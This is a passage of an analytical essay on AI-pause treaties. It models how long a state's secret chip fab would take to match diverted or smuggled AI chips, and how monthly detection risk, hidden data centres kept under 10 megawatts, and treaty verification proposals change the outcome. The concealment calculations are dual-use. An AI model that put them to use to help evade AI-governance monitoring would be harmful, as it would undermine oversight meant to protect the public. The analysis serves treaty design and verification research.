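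The opening date is also the least certain input. If digging and installation put the opening in month 39, the fab makes 80,000 H100-equivalents by month 48 and 1.6 million by month 84. With the slowest excavation considered earlier, it opens in month 51 and makes 1 million by month 84. If the state spent two years preparing the site and buying tools before the decision, the time to 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 46 months to 22.

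Breakout time also depends on how much computing power counts as a breakout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants AI development halted, would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 at half its peak speed does about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would pass that limit in 12 days. The hidden fab would start enough wafers for 1,000 H100-equivalents in its first month. With a limit that low, nearly all of the breakout time is the wait for the fab to open plus the three months or so that a wafer takes to finish, so capacity and yield hardly matter.

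### How generous the example is

Some of the assumptions overstate the hidden fab's output. One is constant yield, since a new fab starts with more defects than it ends with. If the defect density started at 0.4 and fell steadily to 0.2 over the ramp-up, output by month 48 would be about 65,000 H100-equivalents instead of 142,000. By month 84 the loss would be only 10%, because most of the wafers would have been made after the ramp-up.

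The conversion to H100-equivalents may also be generous. It uses the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is 77% of an H100's. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who found that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's performance. Using their figure would reduce every total by about a fifth, including the reference fab's.

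However, the example assumes that the fabs discard every die with a flaw. If the chip could work with two faulty blocks, as in the earlier example, the reference fab's lead at month 84 would shrink from 5.5 times to 3.8 times. That figure doesn't account for the blocks that are switched off.

A comparison with real production suggests that the totals are too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports an estimate that new American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own fabs were expected to make that year, so expected domestic production was less than 500,000. At full capacity, the hidden fab would make about 570,000 H100-equivalents a year from only 5,000 wafer starts a month, a small fraction of SMIC's advanced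 capacity. SMIC uses most of that capacity for other chips, but it would still be surprising if a secret plant outproduced China's entire AI chip industry, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory described earlier is a good reason to doubt that it could.

Suppose the state had undeclared memory for only 300,000 H100-equivalents a year. The hidden fab would then have made about 1.0 million by month 84, and the reference fab 1.5 million. The gap narrows because neither fab can use its full output, and what remains comes almost entirely from the hidden fab opening later. If memory is the real limit, delay is the main penalty for a treaty violator, and lower yield and smaller capacity matter little.

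### Adding the chance of discovery

So far nobody has found the fab. Suppose instead that inspectors or intelligence agencies have the same chance *p* of finding it every month, starting from the decision to cheat, and that discovery stops production. Then

expected output = the sum, over all months, of that month's output × (1 − p)^(months since the decision)

If the hidden fab can be discovered, delay leaves fewer months of production before any given date and makes each of those months less likely to happen. At a 2% monthly chance of discovery, opening the fab one month later lowers its expected output through month 84 by 3.8%, compared with 2.8% if there is no risk of discovery.

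The last column of the table is for a fab that is just as likely to be found but has none of the other penalties.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Chance the hidden fab reaches first wafers | Chance it reaches a million H100-equivalents | Expected output by month 84 | Same, without the other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.7 million | 9.3 million |
| 1% | 70% | 50% | 0.89 million | 5.3 million |
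| 2% | 48% | 25% | 0.47 million | 3.1 million |
| 3% | 33% | 12% | 0.25 million | 1.8 million |

The ratio between the last two columns rises from 5.5 to 7.4 as discovery becomes more likely, because the slower fab spends longer at risk before it makes anything.

The measures that delay a fab are also meant to make it harder to find, so the state faces a trade-off. A fab that opens in month 24 with a 3% monthly risk of detection has a 48% chance of opening undetected, as does one that opens in month 36 with a 2% monthly risk. A year spent on concealment must therefore cut the monthly risk by about a third just to leave the chance of opening unchanged, and the state still loses a year of output.

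Nobody has measured *p* for a fab. The nearest figure is for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips reached China in breach of American export controls, uses a central assumption that journalists and prosecutors had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If 25% were the chance of catching one operation over two years, the monthly chance would be about 1.2%, and the 10 to 80% range would give 0.4 to 6.5%.

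The analogy with smuggling is loose. Smuggling consists of many separate shipments, while a fab stays in one place for years and employs hundreds of people. Intelligence agencies can also see things that reporters can't. These differences suggest a higher risk of detection for the fab, but a government can protect its own secret site far better than a smuggler can protect a shell company.

The risk of detection is also likely to rise with the fab's output, because the chips need data centres to run in. At the earlier figure of 190 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents made at 7 nm, they would need about 270 megawatts by month 48 and 3.2 gigawatts by month 84. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images recognised every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample didn't include sites that someone had tried to hide,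 and a state could disguise some of its sites as ordinary industry. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the state would need about 27 by month 48 and more than 300 by month 84. The paper cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so building more than 300 just under that size would be a major national project.

The state might also lose the chips it already has if the fab is discovered, for instance because other governments destroy them. If discovery means losing the chips, the expected stock is the total made so far times the chance that nobody has found the fab. At a 2% monthly risk of discovery, the expected stock peaks at about 330,000 H100-equivalents around month 97 and then falls, which gives the state a reason to use its chips instead of waiting to collect more.

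### Chips that a state could hide instead

A state that wants undeclared computing power can also keep or buy finished chips. They come with memory attached, and the state doesn't have to wait three years for the first one.

Smuggling into China shows how large this source can be. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents had reached the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up alleged cases on the export side, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

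The two calculations roughly agree, but they are not very strong evidence for each other. Some of the same chips may appear in both, and each depends on a guess about how much trade goes undetected. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Courts had not settled most of the allegations. Epoch AI's lower bound is about the same as the alleged total, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher.

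A treaty signed by China would presumably make smuggling harder by ending the country's open market in controlled chips. Selling them is legal there now, so dealers can advertise, and reporters counted about 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. But a government breaking its own treaty would find it easier to leave some of the chips it already owns undeclared than to smuggle in more.

The number of chips that could disappear this way depends on how well other governments can trace them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which it treats as a rough upper limit on the largest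 hidden cluster.

The most detailed estimate of what a cheating state could hide comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It describes Plan A, a recommended policy in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that the effort would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In one branch, the secret project has about 500,000.

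Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the share of existing chips that could be traced at 98.5%. Investigators would find most of them in huge data centres and trace others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is better read as a cautious upper limit on the hidden share than as a central estimate.

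The table shows when the example's hidden fab would have made as much computing power as each of these sources. It counts each chip of unknown ownership as one H100-equivalent, which is only roughly right.

| Source of hidden computing power | H100-equivalents | Month in which the hidden fab has made as much | Month for the reference fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion in *AI 2040*, low end | 200,000 | 50 | 29 |
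| Secret project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 58 | 32 |
| Smuggling to China through 2025, median | 660,000 | 62 | 34 |
| Chips that investigators could not trace | about 1 million | 69 | 36 |
| Diversion in *AI 2040*, high end | 2.8 million | 107 | 46 |

A hidden fab would need more than four years to match the low end of the diversion estimate, and about five to match what smugglers probably moved into China in roughly two years. Building one looks like a poor plan for a state in a hurry. The penalties of concealment explain much of this, since the reference fab would match every source in the table within four years.

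The two approaches can be combined, however. If the secret project in *AI 2040* began with 500,000 H100-equivalents and also had the hidden fab, its stock would double by about month 58. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden stock of 1.5% to take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. A working hidden fab would presumably shorten that time.

### What treaty proposals say about fabs

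People who have worked on verification mostly think that governments could monitor chip production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI paper, says the chip supply chain is narrow and well suited to monitoring. It recommends that inspectors track chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and new training methods will let many data centres work together as one. *How to Catch a GPU* goes further and says covert fabs can't make leading AI chips today, and won't for some years, because the fabs needed are too large and complex.

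As better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI system needs, a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits, and the paper accepts that a smaller and simpler fab could then be enough. But it argues that hidden data centres would become a problem first, because a data centre big enough to break the lower limit would be smaller than the fab that supplied it.

MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the operations needed to train an AI system to a given level fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a project that needed a million H100-equivalents at the time of the decision would need about 37,000 three years later, when the hidden fab opens, and about 12,000 a year after that. The fab would have made enough chips by about month 41. A state that had hidden 100,000 chips at the start would have had enough by month 26, without building a fab.

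That is why the MIRI draft would restrict AI research as well as chips. If the research restriction worked, the amount of computing power required would stop falling, so large amounts of it and a hidden fab would both keep their value.

Most treaty proposals still cover chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight, of which six would track newly made chips and three would send inspectors into fabs. Only two would cap production, and two would control exports of fab equipment. The paper recommends tracking chipmaking machines along with the chips. The evidence on concealment supports this, since a fab can't open without lithography machines, and its opening date has the biggest effect on early output.

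If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a halt to superintelligence. The notes to its online draft treaty describe the chip supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. They propose monitoring high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines first. A secret fab would have to escape notice at most of these points, and doing without EUV, as SMIC does, would remove only one.

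The draft presumes that members may buy AI chips but not the machines that make them, because the chips last only a few years, whereas a fab can keep making them for many. The main concern in the notes is a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry as a member and then withdraws. That country would face no concealment penalty. With the reference fab running at full capacity, it could make a million H100-equivalents in six months, compared with 69 months for the hidden fab. But it would be doing so openly, so other governments could respond at once.

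Plan A relies on the same few factories. Astral Codex Ten calls control of new chips the easy part, because the companies that make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two, and auditors in the factories could follow each chip to a licensed data centre. This works well for declared fabs but less well for an undeclared one, which would have no auditors. The protection against an undeclared fab is the difficulty of equipping and staffing it without anyone noticing.

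Some people still worry that a pause would hold back the states that keep their promises while a secret project carried on. If so, a long enough pause would end with the least trustworthy state in the lead. MIRI's draft says that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realize what superintelligence could do for them, and that such facilities could undermine an agreement.

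The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would progress slowly in a world with 200 million, because it would have only 0.25% of the total. Plan A deliberately lets legal computing power grow, which shrinks the hidden share further. But if the deal collapsed, governments could seize a much larger stock of legal chips and put them to forbidden uses.

### When a long treaty makes a slow fab dangerous

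The length of the treaty matters because diverted chips wear out, while a fab keeps producing new ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them. If a state decided to build a hidden fab on the day a two-year treaty began, the fab would not have processed a wafer by the time the treaty ended. Under a treaty that lasted for decades, it could run for most of that time.

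If every chip fails after exactly five years, the chips a state hid at the start are useless by month 60, unless it kept some in storage. By then the hidden fab has made 570,000 H100-equivalents, and it makes another 570,000 every year. Its working stock reaches 1.7 million by month 84 and 2.8 million by month 120, then levels off because chips fail as fast as the fab replaces them. The stock would level off at about 5.2 million instead if the fab's engineers eventually got the defect density down to 0.1, which seems quite possible because a long treaty gives them years to practise.

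Whether 2.8 million is a lot depends on what everyone else has. It is 1.4% of the 200 million in the *AI 2040* scenario, and 1.4% is also the top of the supplement's range for diverted chips. But if a treaty had frozen the world's stock at its end-of-2025 level, about 22 million on Epoch AI's figures, the fab would provide 13% as much as all the legal chips combined.

A ban on making new chips would raise that share every year. The notes to the draft treaty suggest such a ban as a fallback if governments can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would be simpler to inspect in one way, because any fab making AI chips would be breaking the rules. But the legal chips would wear out, and after five years or so a state with a hidden fab might be the only one with new chips. A successful secret fab would therefore bring the largest reward under a ban.

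In its draft, MIRI considers going further and dismantling the existing chips and the supply chain, and suggests that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild AI infrastructure. The hidden fab in the example needs only three years to open, but it depends on machines that ASML and other companies have already built. If governments had destroyed those machines and closed the factories that make them, the state would first have to recreate the toolmakers, and the time added by hiding the fab would be a small part of the delay.

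The chance of discovery limits a covert fab's expected output, however long the treaty lasts. At a 2% monthly risk, the example fab's expected lifetime output would be only about 900,000 H100-equivalents, even if it could run forever. At 1%, it would be 2.9 million. A treaty meant to last decades therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors keep looking. If the monthly risk fell from 2% to 1% after ten quiet years, because budgets shrank or governments lost interest, a fab the state started then would have about three times the expected output of one it started when the treaty began.
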